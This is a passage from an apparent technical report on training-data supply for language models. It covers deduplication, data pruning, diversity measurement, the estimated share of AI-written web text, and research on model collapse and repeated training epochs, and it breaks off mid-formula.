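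Text can also be redundant without being identical. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, contains pairs of flight advertisements that differ only in the places, dates and number of flights. Once a model has learned the template, each further advertisement teaches it only a few names and numbers.

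Lee and colleagues also tested how well Transformer-XL, an existing model trained on sentences from news sites, predicted test sentences. Its perplexity (lower means better prediction) was 10.1 on sentences with a near copy in its training data and 23.6 on the others. Some of that gap may exist because sentences that many sites copy are formulaic and would be easier to predict anyway.

### The effective number of examples

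Statisticians meet the same problem in surveys. A pollster who interviews 1,000 people from one town learns less about a country than one who interviews 1,000 people from all over it, because neighbours tend to give similar answers. If n answers each have variance σ² and are independent, their average has variance σ²/n. If every pair of answers has correlation r, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (n − 1)r. The effective sample size is the number of independent answers that would give an equally precise average:

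effective sample size = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With n = 1,000 and r = 0.01, this is 1,000/10.99, or about 91. Ten thousand items would count as 99, and no sample, however large, could count as more than 1/r, or 100. A correlation of 0.01 is too weak to notice by comparing two items, but it makes nearly all of a large sample redundant.

For a large language model, the formula is only an analogy, because it describes how precisely a sample estimates a single average, and a model learns a huge number of separate things. Reports on two matches may share most of their vocabulary but contain different results. The formula also assumes that every pair of items is equally correlated, but most pairs of web pages have almost nothing in common and a few are near copies. If new pages keep covering new subjects, the average correlation falls as the dataset grows, and there is no ceiling.

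*Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (Kazdan, Levi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the formula to training by replacing r with ρ/K. K is the effective number of different meanings in the source of the documents. ρ is between 0 and 1 and measures the extent to which two documents with the same meaning push a model's parameters in the same direction. The ceiling is then K/ρ. For a source with a million meanings, it is 10 million documents if ρ is 0.1 and 2 million if ρ is 0.5.

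The researchers expected ρ to be larger for more capable models, which would mean that the same dataset is more redundant for a better model. To test this, they translated 1,000 educational web pages into Chinese, French and German and compared the parameter changes that each version would cause. In weak models, the effects of a page and its translation were often no more alike than those of two unrelated English pages, but in stronger models they were consistently more alike.

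Kazdan and colleagues then trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on pages drawn repeatedly from pools of 100,000 to 100 million pages. Even small pools raised the loss of the smallest models only slightly, but the penalty grew quickly with model size. A developer who tested a dataset only on small models could therefore miss the problem. However, these models were too small to recognise that two differently worded pages meant the same thing, so the experiment used exact copies, which Kazdan and colleagues call a worst case. It is still a prediction that paraphrases and translations would harm a large model as much.

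### What happens when developers remove duplicates

If copies teach a model little, removing them should do little harm. Lee and colleagues wrote two programs to find copies. One flags pairs of documents that share most of their five-token sequences and differ by few edits. It marked 3% of the documents in C4 and 14% of those in RealNews, a collection of news articles. The other finds passages of at least 50 tokens that appear word for word more than once. It marked 7% of the tokens in C4 and 19% of those in RealNews. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs appeared in C4 more than 61,000 times.

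*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on C4, a dataset of web text, and on two versions of it with duplicates removed. The models trained on the smaller versions predicted unduplicated web pages about as well as the original model, and one of them had a perplexity on Wikipedia almost 3 points lower, which means it predicted the text better. After one epoch, 1.9% of the tokens that the original model generated belonged to long passages copied from its training data, compared with less than 0.2% for the other two. Deduplication soon became routine. According to *GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022), nearly every model with more than 20 billion parameters whose developers had described their data in enough detail had used some form of it.

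Word matching misses copies whose files differ, such as the same photograph with a new border. *SemDeDup* (Abbas, Tirumala and colleagues, 2023) used embeddings to search for these. It sorted 440 million web images into 50,000 clusters, compared the images within each cluster, and kept one from every group whose similarity exceeded a chosen threshold. At a strict threshold, half the images had at least one near copy. One cluster held about 307,000 copies of the European Union flag, and another held about 318,000 copies of an icon reading "Image not found."

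Abbas and colleagues then trained CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, on what was left. Removing 37% of the images did not lower its accuracy on ImageNet. Removing half of them halved the training time and lowered accuracy only from 68.7% to 68.3%. Removing images at random lowered accuracy much more. When they trained somewhat longer on the remaining half, accuracy rose to 69.2%, with a quarter less training than the original model.

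The gains for text were smaller. C4 had already been deduplicated once, and Abbas and colleagues saved only 10 to 15% of the compute by pruning it further and training for longer on the rest. Redundancy varies greatly between datasets. *ManufactuBERT* (2025), which presents a model for manufacturing text, reports removing about 80% of the documents selected from FineWeb, a large web dataset. The share was this high mainly because FineWeb's makers had deduplicated each of its many crawls separately. *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI* (2025) reports removing about 30% of its training video.

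*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) points out that no method finds every copy, partly because "duplicate" has several reasonable definitions. Strict methods can also remove too much. *CuraWeb* (2026) found web clusters of up to hundreds of thousands of documents, some as much as 99.96% duplicated, but also found that deleting everything above a fixed similarity threshold removed valuable technical documents. It therefore uses a weighted vote for borderline cases.

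In one experiment in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), small models trained on 100 million tokens of extra-deduplicated C4 had a higher loss on ordinary C4 than models trained on the same amount of ordinary C4. One likely reason is that ordinary C4 is full of templates, which a model predicts better after seeing more of them. If so, the higher loss is a poor measure of how useful the model is.

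### Choosing the most informative examples

Developers can go further and discard easy examples. In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) calculated how much this could help a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates two groups of points with a flat boundary. Points are easier to classify the farther they are from the true boundary. When a perceptron learns from random points, each new point provides less information than the last, because most fall where the answer is already clear. Its error is then inversely proportional to the number of points.

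Suppose a developer keeps only the hardest points, and keeps a smaller share of the collection as it grows. In the theory, the information from each additional point then levels off at one nat, or about 1.4 bits, instead of shrinking towards zero, and the error falls at least exponentially with the number of points kept.

When data is scarce, it is better to keep the easy examples than the hard ones. Easy examples show roughly where the boundary between categories is, and a model that has only seen unusual cases may fit those and get the ordinary ones wrong. Once there is plenty of data, it is better to keep the hard examples, because they add detail to what the model has already learned from the easy ones. Sorscher and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a neural network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

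Real datasets could be cut by less than the theory suggested. With the best scoring methods, networks trained on about 80% of ImageNet did nearly as well as networks trained on all of it, but most other methods gave worse results. A network already trained on a larger image collection needed further training on only 10% of CIFAR-10 to match or beat its performance with the full set.

In the theory, the gains from pruning also depend heavily on ranking the examples correctly. If the classifier that ranks them is 10 degrees away from the true boundary, a developer with a very large dataset gains nothing from keeping less than 24% of it. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that scoring methods generally fail when a developer keeps 30% of the data or less, and so cannot beat the usual power law.

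Sorscher and colleagues' exponential curve counts only the examples that are left after pruning. To stay on that curve, a developer has to select from an ever larger collection. Pruning can therefore save a lot of compute, but it can't replace new data for a developer who has already collected everything available.

### Common and rare concepts

Abbas and colleagues give the example of two photographs of different golden retrievers in different parks, which contain overlapping information even though they aren't duplicates. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) provide data for estimating how quickly the value of such images declines. They counted how often 4,029 concepts, including animals, objects, scenes and actions, appeared in five collections of captioned images, and compared these counts with how well 34 models recognised, retrieved or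 drew each concept.

Performance rose by about the same amount for every tenfold increase in a concept's frequency. At that rate, going from 100 images of a concept to 1,000 helps as much as going from 10,000 to 100,000. The first step takes 900 new images and the second takes 90,000, so each new image in the first step improves performance 100 times as much on average.

Common concepts might be easier, or the training images might resemble the test images more closely. Udandarao and colleagues checked the second possibility by removing the 50 million training images most like those in the tests, and the trend remained. The trend also appeared when they used artificial images and captions with concept frequencies they controlled.

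Most concepts were rare in all five image collections, and the rare ones were largely the same in each, even though the collections had different sources and filters. Another web crawl would therefore mostly add images of things that are already common. This overlap is some of the best evidence that new data can resemble old data even when it contains no machine-written text. It also suggests that developers could gain more by searching for images of rare concepts than by enlarging the crawl.

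### Varying diversity while holding quantity fixed

Feng and Frank (2026), in *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, trained small models on exactly 100,000 words each of speech recorded around 1, 3, 10 or 18 young children. On held-out speech from all the children, the loss fell by about 0.124 bits per word for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of the number of children, which works out to about 0.36 bits per word from one child to 18.

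However, scores on a grammar test did not clearly improve. The gain in prediction closely followed how well the word frequencies in the training data matched those in the test data. In a related experiment, models trained on one child's recordings predicted new speech around that child 0.77 bits per word better than speech around other children. About 95% of this advantage came from words the models had not seen in training, which made up only 6% of the test words. Diversity seems to have helped here mainly by covering more of what the test contained, so a developer who only wanted to predict one household's speech would have been better off with less diverse data.

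*Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models II* (2026) reports a similar comparison in post-training, for a method in which a model learns from a stronger model's assessment of its answers. Training on sixteen questions of different types gave an accuracy of 70.9%. Training on sixteen questions of one type gave 69.9%, about the same as training on four questions of different types, which corresponds to an r of about 0.2 in the formula. This estimate is very rough because the two accuracies differ by only one percentage point.

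*From Macro to Micro* (2025) compared sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples for fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers. Larger sets usually produced better models, but some smaller sets with more varied wording in the answers beat larger, less varied ones.

Too much variety can also reduce learning when training is short. *Facts in Stats* (2025) placed the same artificial facts in different numbers of contexts. After 3,000 training steps, models trained with a moderate number of contexts recalled the facts best. A model that sees a fact in very few contexts may not separate it from the surrounding text. Models trained with very many contexts had not yet had time to learn even those contexts.

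### How researchers measure diversity

A scaling law that included diversity would be useful. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) mentions a 2024 attempt in which the effective number of training tokens depends on both the quantity and the diversity of the text. But this requires measuring diversity, and different measures can give quite different results.

A simple way to measure repetition in a dataset is to compress it. A program such as gzip shortens a file by replacing repeated strings with references to earlier ones, so a file that shrinks a lot is repetitive. This takes little compute, but it only detects repeated wording, so it can't detect that a page and its translation have the same content. Gzip also searches only the previous 32,000 characters or so, so it misses two copies of an article that are far apart in a large dataset.

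Embeddings can capture similarity of meaning. The most common measure is the average distance between the embeddings of all pairs of texts, which is closely related to the average similarity that Satharasi and Iyengar tracked for Wikipedia. But an average can miss heavy duplication. If a few pages in a large and varied dataset have thousands of copies each, most pairs are still unrelated, so the average hardly changes.

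*The Vendi Score* (2022) proposes a measure that can be read as the number of completely different items in a collection. It starts with a table of the similarities between all n items, divided by n. The table has n eigenvalues, λ, which describe how much of the collection lies in each of n independent directions. Since the eigenvalues add up to 1, they can be treated as shares, and the score is the exponential of their entropy:

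Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

Two unrelated texts have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0.5 and a score of 2. Two identical texts have eigenvalues of 1 and 0 and a score of 1. Two texts with a similarity of 0.9 have eigenvalues of 0.95 and 0.05 and a score of about 1.22. A set of 100 documents containing 50 copies each of two unrelated articles would still score only 2.

Another version, the order-2 score, is 1/Σλ². This equals n/(1 + (n − 1)q), where q is the average squared similarity between pairs, so it is the formula for effective sample size with q in place of r. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted web design, applied it to 73 websites and got 12.0, with a 95% interval of 9.1 to 15.0. Sorting the websites into types and counting the types gave 6.0 or 8.0, depending on the formula. Comparing only the tops of the pages raised the Vendi score to as much as 16.3.

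The disagreement arises partly because diversity has several components. Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, distinguish the number of categories, how evenly items are spread across them, and how different the categories are from one another. They built sets of 10,000 Wikipedia sentences, varying one component at a time, and tested whether 21 measures ranked the sets correctly. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, the best measure averaged 0.88 and the Vendi score averaged 0.77. No measure responded to only one component.

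Average pairwise distance did well on artificial data, but its score fell by roughly half on real sentences, and its results changed with the embedding model. Su and colleagues advise against using it. These problems, along with the effect of text length, are reasons to be cautious about the Wikipedia trend.

Which of two datasets is more diverse can depend on the measure. *Measuring Data Diversity for Instruction Tuning* (2025) compares samples from Alpaca and Dolly, two sets of example instructions and answers. Dolly is about 17% more diverse when measured by the distance between each example and its nearest neighbours, but Alpaca is more diverse when measured by how evenly the examples spread across clusters. The average distance between pairs of examples is almost the same for both.

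### When similar data is better

Filtering for quality usually makes a dataset narrower, but it often improves the model anyway. The selected web text that did so well in Patel and Han's experiments is one example. In *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025), a 7-billion-parameter model given further training on Romanian web text also scored higher on translated exams when the text was filtered.

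*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) concludes that quality filters help mainly by discarding bad text, and that small collections of excellent text are too uniform to be good training data on their own. Filters can also discard useful variety. In *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026), a popular quality filter kept too little computer code, and adding code selected for diversity gave the best overall results.

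The benefit of filtering also depends on how much compute a developer has. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) studied training with abundant compute and scarce data, and found that not filtering at all worked best. Large models trained for long enough even benefited from text most developers would reject. Filtering is most useful when there is more text than a developer has the compute to process, so a developer who is running out of text has good reason to keep more of it.

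Models also need some repetition to learn rare facts. Ten pages about the same minor battle look redundant by most measures, but a model that has read only one of them may not remember the date. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026) trained small models on an artificial dataset of 60 million distinct tokens for about 655 passes, or 39.3 billion tokens in total, to make sure they memorised every fact. Ordinary training may need far fewer passes, but one mention is often not enough. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that answering questions from memory depends on memorisation, but they did not test whether removing duplicates makes models worse at answering such questions.

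### What redundancy costs a developer

Similar data teaches a model less, at least once the model has learned what the examples share, but developers can remove much of the redundant text before training. In the earlier example, a developer doubles a 10-trillion-token dataset by adding text that is half repeats. Removing the repeats leaves 15 trillion distinct tokens, and one pass through them takes a quarter less compute than a pass through all 20 trillion. Finding the repeats takes comparatively little compute. For Abbas and colleagues' images, it took about 1% of the compute used for training.

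The amount of non-redundant text published each year matters more than the share of text that is redundant. If that share rose from 50% to 90% while people published ten times as much text, developers would have twice as much non-redundant text each year. They would have to collect and filter more text to find it, but progress from data would not have to slow.

Removing redundant text shrinks the usable stock, but if datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, losing even half the stock would make text run out only about nine months sooner.

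## Machine-written text and the uniformity of new data

The third premise of the stall argument requires that something is making new text more alike than old text was. Copies and templates aren't enough to show this, because the web was full of them long before language models could write. AI is the obvious candidate. If models write much of what people now publish, and write it in much the same way, each new crawl of the web will add less than the one before. Some researchers also fear a feedback loop, in which models trained on machine-written text produce worse text for the next models to train on.

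### How much of the web AI writes

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* gives the most thorough estimate for the whole web, based on 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots taken between January 2019 and August 2026. The share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year from early 2023 to early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. By August 2026, the share was 29.5% on .com sites but only about 6% on .edu and .gov sites, which belong mostly to American universities and government bodies.

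Any crawl includes many old pages, so the share of machine-written text is higher among new ones. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), a study for the American polling organisation Pew Research Center, sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 crawls and looked separately at pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) took monthly samples of newly archived English websites from the Internet Archive. Graphite, a marketing agency, checked 55,400 English articles and list-style posts for machine-written text, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

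| Source | Pages counted | Share AI-written or AI-edited |
|---|---|---|
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | All crawled pages, August 2026 | 24% |
| *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* | English-only pages, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, July 2026 | 35% |
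| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, first half of 2025 | up to 35% |
| Graphite, in Axios | New English articles, early 2025 to March 2026 | about 50% |

Graphite's estimate of the AI-written share of new articles rose to 36% within a year of ChatGPT's release and 48% within two, and has stayed near half since. That is far below the 90% of online content that a 2022 report from the European police agency Europol expected to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). The AI share of the whole web could still be growing faster than the share of new articles, because old human-written pages make up a shrinking part of each crawl. AI text may also still be spreading through other kinds of page, such as product descriptions and company sites.

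### How far to trust the detectors

All these figures come from programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. Some are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. The best known of these come from the company Pangram. Others, such as Binoculars, rely on machine-written text being unusually easy for a language model to predict.

Both kinds of detector flag some human text as AI-written and miss some AI text. On pages from 2019 to 2021, when almost nobody published AI text, Pangram's open model flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. On a standard benchmark, it caught 72% of the English texts that AI had written entirely, but only 36% of the AI texts in other languages.

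Researchers who know these error rates can correct for them:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

If the open model flagged 25% of English-only pages, the true share would be (0.25 − 0.045)/(0.72 − 0.045), or about 30%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* refines this correction by using separate error rates for different languages, text lengths and types of site.

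Its estimate for English pages is still three times as high as Pew Research Center's, although both studies sampled Common Crawl and used Pangram's open model. Pew did not correct for missed pages, but a correction would explain little of the gap. Assuming a detection rate of 72% and a false-alarm rate of 1%, which is about what Pew found on pages from before ChatGPT, Pew's 10% becomes 13%. Pew's lower false-alarm rate suggests it set a stricter threshold, which would miss more pages that AI had only edited. The other study also left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. The share of existing English pages with AI text is therefore uncertain by a factor of about three, though both studies show it rising quickly.

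Pew also ran 62,370 pages through Pangram's commercial model, and the two models agreed on 96% of them. The high agreement is only limited reassurance, because most pages were written by people and easy to agree on. Pew's statistics imply that both models flagged only about half of the pages that at least one flagged. The commercial models very rarely flag human writing. A newer one flagged only 2 of 20,100 pages from before 2022.

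The estimates for new pages agree better, but only 10% to 15% of the pages in Pew's samples carried a publication date, and dated pages are probably more often news and blog posts than the rest. All the counts also include text that a person wrote and AI revised. Such text can still add something new to the web, as when a local historian asks a chatbot to tidy up an article.

### How alike AI answers are

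The share of AI text matters less if that text is as varied as human writing. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) measured how similar AI answers are, using 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto for a social media page about success. In 79% of cases, the average cosine similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages from 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's models wrote the same motto word for word.

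Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that these numbers lack a proper baseline. Answers to unrelated requests have a similarity of only about 0.1, but any two sensible answers to the same question will be more similar than that because they share a subject and some vocabulary. From part of the original data, they picked out pairs of answers that expressed different ideas, such as one comparing time to a river and another comparing it to a thief. Even these pairs had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests.

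So a good part of the measured sameness comes from answering the same question, but not all of it does. When asked for a metaphor about time, the original models mentioned a river in 90% of their answers, and a newer set did so in 80%. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, and neither study shows how often they would do so today. Schaeffer and colleagues began collecting human answers but gave up because they suspected most of the paid participants had used AI.

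*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) pools five datasets of ideas, mostly for products and business, and finds the AI ideas less varied than the human ideas in all five. The gap ranged from small to very large. The models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) cites a finding more relevant to training data. As a collection of AI texts grows, it gains new content more slowly than a collection of human texts does, even when researchers vary the instructions or settings.

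Better instructions help somewhat. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise.

### Writing with AI help

People co-write much of the AI text on the web, which could preserve some variety. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an early experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He, in which people wrote argumentative essays alone, with GPT-3, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback. Essays written with InstructGPT were more alike than the others, while plain GPT-3 made no clear difference. This suggests that the sameness comes at least partly from post-training, which developers can change. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) summarises a similar result for fiction, in which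 ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike.

The meta-analysis *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025) estimates that AI help reduces diversity by an average of 0.86 standard deviations. This is a large effect, but the estimate is based on six results with 1,017 participants, and the 95% interval runs from 0.40 to 1.33.

The loss of diversity seems to depend on what AI is used for. In the experiments in *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), people's metaphors became more alike mainly when AI supplied the ideas. When people supplied their own ideas, groups with varied language backgrounds kept their advantage in diversity even though AI helped with the writing. A web where half of new articles involve AI could therefore be much more varied than one where AI supplied the ideas for half of them.

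### Whether the web has become more uniform

Dolezal and colleagues measured how similar pages on the web are to each other. The average similarity between two AI-written pages was 0.0701, 33% higher than the 0.0526 between two human-written pages. Months with more AI text also had higher average similarity, with a correlation of 0.47.

Both numbers are close to zero because two random web pages are usually unrelated. If the similarity between a human page and an AI page is midway between these numbers, a web that is 35% AI-written would have an average similarity of about 0.059, only 12% higher than a fully human-written one. Part of the difference between the numbers may also come from subject matter, since AI text is most common on commercial sites, and product pages tend to resemble one another whoever writes them. The monthly correlation is weak evidence of causation, since anything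 else that changed steadily between 2022 and 2025 would also correlate with the spread of AI.

The same study found no significant change in writing style, in how well pages compress, or in the rate of factual errors. In its survey, 83% of American adults had leaned towards agreeing that AI was making distinct writing styles disappear. Pew did find that dashes of the kind chatbots often use were about twice as frequent in 2026 as in 2023, and that sentences of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" had nearly tripled. But these sentences still appeared only about 2.4 times per 10,000 words, so they can hardly affect what a model learns from the rest of the text.

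So the third premise is probably true in a weak form. AI texts are more alike than human texts, and they make up a growing part of the web. But the AI share of new articles has levelled off near half, which doesn't suggest that all new text will eventually be redundant, and AI pages may be adding to human ones rather than replacing them.

### Model collapse with 100 numbers

A separate worry, called model collapse, is that machine-written text could make models worse. A small example shows how this can happen. We first draw 100 numbers from a normal distribution, or bell curve, with mean 0 and variance 1. We then fit a new bell curve to them by maximum likelihood, choosing the mean and variance that make those numbers most probable. Next, we draw 100 numbers from the fitted curve, discard the old ones, and fit again.

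The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the numbers from their own mean. A sample always lies a little closer to its own mean than to the true mean, so with 100 numbers this estimate is on average 1% too low. Each round multiplies the expected variance by 0.99, so after 100 rounds it is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of its starting value.

Most runs end below that average because a few high-variance runs pull it up. After 100 rounds, the median variance is about 13% of its starting value. Correcting the 1% bias keeps the expected variance at 1, but the median still falls to about 36% because random errors multiply from round to round. For example, a 10% fall followed by a 10% rise leaves the variance 1% lower. The mean also wanders, typically ending about 0.8 from zero.

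With 10,000 numbers per round, the expected variance would still be 99% of its original value after 100 rounds. Language models train on trillions of tokens, so common patterns should survive for a very long time. Rare ones are more easily lost. If a topic comes up three times on average in a dataset, there is a 5% chance that it won't come up at all, and once the old data is gone, the missing topic can't be recovered. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes the usual distinction between early collapse, when a model loses rare content, and late collapse, when its output has narrowed so much that it no longer resembles the original data.

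### The experiment in Nature

The idea became widely known through a 2024 paper in Nature by Ilia Shumailov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They took OPT-125m, a language model from Meta with only 125 million parameters, and trained it further on Wikipedia articles. For each block of 64 tokens in the articles, they had the model write the next 64, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the real one. They trained the next generation of the model on the artificial text, had it write another dataset, and so on.

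When each generation of models was trained only on text from the previous one, perplexity on real articles rose from about 20 to 28, an increase in loss of about 0.34. The later models also produced strange text. Given the start of a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth generation continued with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

In another run, each generation's training data also included a random 10% of the original articles, and performance got only slightly worse. The number example is similar. If 10 of the 100 numbers in each round come from the original distribution, the expected variance settles at about 95% of its starting value, because those 10 numbers keep the fit close to the original distribution.

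### Keeping the old data

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues questioned the assumption that new data replaces the old in each generation of models. They compared this with accumulating data, so that every model trains on the original data plus everything generated since.

They worked this out exactly for linear regression, which predicts a quantity as a weighted sum of several inputs. Suppose there are d inputs, T examples per round and random noise with variance σ². The expected error after n rounds, beyond the noise that nobody can predict, is:

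replacing: n × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

accumulating: at most (π²/6) × σ²d/(T − d − 1)

The error grows without limit when each round's data replaces the earlier data, reaching 100 times its first-round level after 100 rounds. When the new data is added to the earlier data instead, the error never exceeds about 1.64 times that level.

The reason is that the old data limits how far each new fit can move. In round n, fitting the earlier n − 1 batches alone would give the previous fit again. The new batch is generated from that fit, so it adds only a new random error, which has a weight of 1/n in the combined data. This adds variance proportional to 1/n², and the total stays bounded however many rounds there are because the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … converges to π²/6.

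The table compares all three arrangements for the example with 100 numbers.

| Data in each round | Expected variance after 100 rounds | Typical drift of the mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 numbers from the last fit | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| 90 from the last fit, 10 from the original distribution | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| All earlier numbers plus 100 from the last fit | 0.98 | 0.13 |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues saw the same contrast when they trained small language models on simple children's stories. Loss rose with each generation when they replaced the data, but not when they accumulated it. But accumulation requires more compute each round because the dataset keeps growing. In a follow-up, Joshua Kazdan and colleagues trained each model on a fixed-size sample of the accumulated data. Loss then rose slowly and seemed to level off.

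A limit on the error is still a modest result. If all 100 batches in the regression had been real, the error would have fallen to about a hundredth of its first-round value. With 99 machine-made batches, the error is about 160 times higher than that. The machine-made data did little harm, but it did not improve the model, because it contained no information that the first batch lacked.

### The dispute over what collapse means

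Elvis Dohmatob and colleagues replied with a more pessimistic result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024). They also studied regression, but a fixed share of their examples followed a slightly wrong rule, as text from an imperfect model would. They found that even when such examples make up only 1% of the dataset, they can stop further data from helping.

In the simplest case, a model fitted to a very large dataset with 1% synthetic data learns a weighted average of the two rules, 99% the right one and 1% the wrong one. The remaining error is the square of the synthetic share times the squared distance between the rules. That is a ten-thousandth of the squared distance with 1% synthetic data, and a sixteenth with 25%. Adding more data of the same mixture can't lower this error. Dohmatob and colleagues also found that larger models can make the problem worse, though not in every case.

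An earlier paper from the same group, *A Tale of Tails* (2024), explains how machine-written text could flatten a scaling law. Chatbots usually skip the least likely next tokens, so their text lacks some of the rarest content. If larger datasets help mainly because they contain ever rarer facts and skills, enlarging a dataset that lacks them stops helping beyond some size.

These results are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues. Accumulating data keeps the error below a ceiling, and contaminated data keeps it above a floor, so both can be true of the same model. The disagreement is largely about which of these to call "collapse". In a 2025 review, *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight meanings of the term in the research. These include error that grows without limit, any increase in error, shrinking variance, the loss of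 rare content and a change in the scaling law.

The review concludes that the catastrophic kinds depend on conditions that developers can easily avoid, especially discarding the real data. Schaeffer also worked on the accumulation paper, so he is not neutral, but his point about definitions is easy to check against the formulas. It matters for the stall argument because a slightly flatter scaling law would slow progress from data, while error that grew without limit would reverse it.

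### What developers do with the web

Developers keep their old data. Common Crawl stores its past snapshots with their dates, so anyone can download web pages as they were before ChatGPT. The 30 snapshots from 2019 to 2021 contain roughly 48 billion captures of pages with enough text to use, though many are repeats. Newer machine-written text can't contaminate this archive, but the archive contains nothing about later events, so developers also need newer pages.

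Model developers also filter crawled text heavily. *Olmo 3* (2025), a paper on a language model with published training data, reports that 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion crawled documents were left after removing repetitive pages, very short ones and those not in English. These filters weren't designed to find AI text, and they would probably let a fluent, false article through.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) tested how much deliberate junk gets past such filters. Some website owners use a tool called Nepenthes to trap AI crawlers in an endless maze of generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots contained 36 of these pages. One ended up in FineWeb, which includes more than 443 million documents from those snapshots. A filter had rated the page 98.5% likely to be English, although its sentences made no sense. One such page in 443 million is harmless, but well-written AI text is much more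 common and harder to filter out.

The mathematical models also assume that each model learns from a single predecessor. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) points out that thousands of models now draw on the same web and add to it. The models' errors might partly cancel out, which would slow any collapse. But Jiang and colleagues found similarities between different companies' models, which suggests that the errors would cancel less than one might hope.

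People also choose what to publish, and often correct it or add facts of their own, whereas in the example with 100 numbers every generated number goes straight back into training. The source of the AI text also seems to matter. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) tested one round of training on various mixtures of human and synthetic text. Training on rephrased web pages, which keep their human content, caused no deterioration at the sizes tested, but training on textbooks that a model wrote from scratch produced some of the patterns that collapse theory predicts. Developers now produce synthetic text on purpose, with checks that ordinary web pages never get.

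This evidence makes a runaway collapse of frontier models unlikely. It also weakens Satharasi and Iyengar's forecast that collapse will begin from 2035, which is based on rising similarity and doesn't account for what developers keep or remove. A more realistic problem is that AI text will dilute the supply of useful data. If developers had to discard the 24% of web pages that contain AI text, and datasets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, text would run out about four months sooner. The effect on later growth in the supply could be larger. If half of all new text added nothing, a stock growing 10% a year would effectively grow about 5%.

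Small collections are at much greater risk because they have less real data to offset machine-written text. *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability* (2026) warns of this risk for medical records. Its experiments included training a small model on 5,000 radiology reports and then on its own output for four generations. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that communities whose languages have little text would suffer most from collapse. AI text is also harder to detect outside English, where even Pangram's newest commercial model missed 29% of AI texts. Nepali has so little public text that a single company publishing machine translations in bulk could add more Nepali to the web than people have written there.

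## Training repeatedly on the same data

A developer whose compute grows faster than its supply of new text can use the extra compute on the text it already has. It can make more passes through the text, train a larger model, train several models, or change what the model has to predict. Most developers of early large language models made only one pass. Researchers have since measured how much new text each method can replace and how much compute it takes.

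### What repeated text is worth

The best-known estimate comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues. They trained more than 400 models with 10 million to 9 billion parameters. In some experiments they fixed the amount of distinct text and varied the model size and the number of passes through the text. In others they fixed the compute and compared one pass through a large sample with several passes through part of it. In the largest of these comparisons, a model with 8.7 billion parameters made four passes through 44 billion tokens. Its loss was only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that made one pass through 178 billion distinct tokens.

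Muennighoff and colleagues assumed that each repetition is worth a constant fraction less than the one before. They then took the Chinchilla formula and replaced the number of tokens with an effective number:

D′ = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

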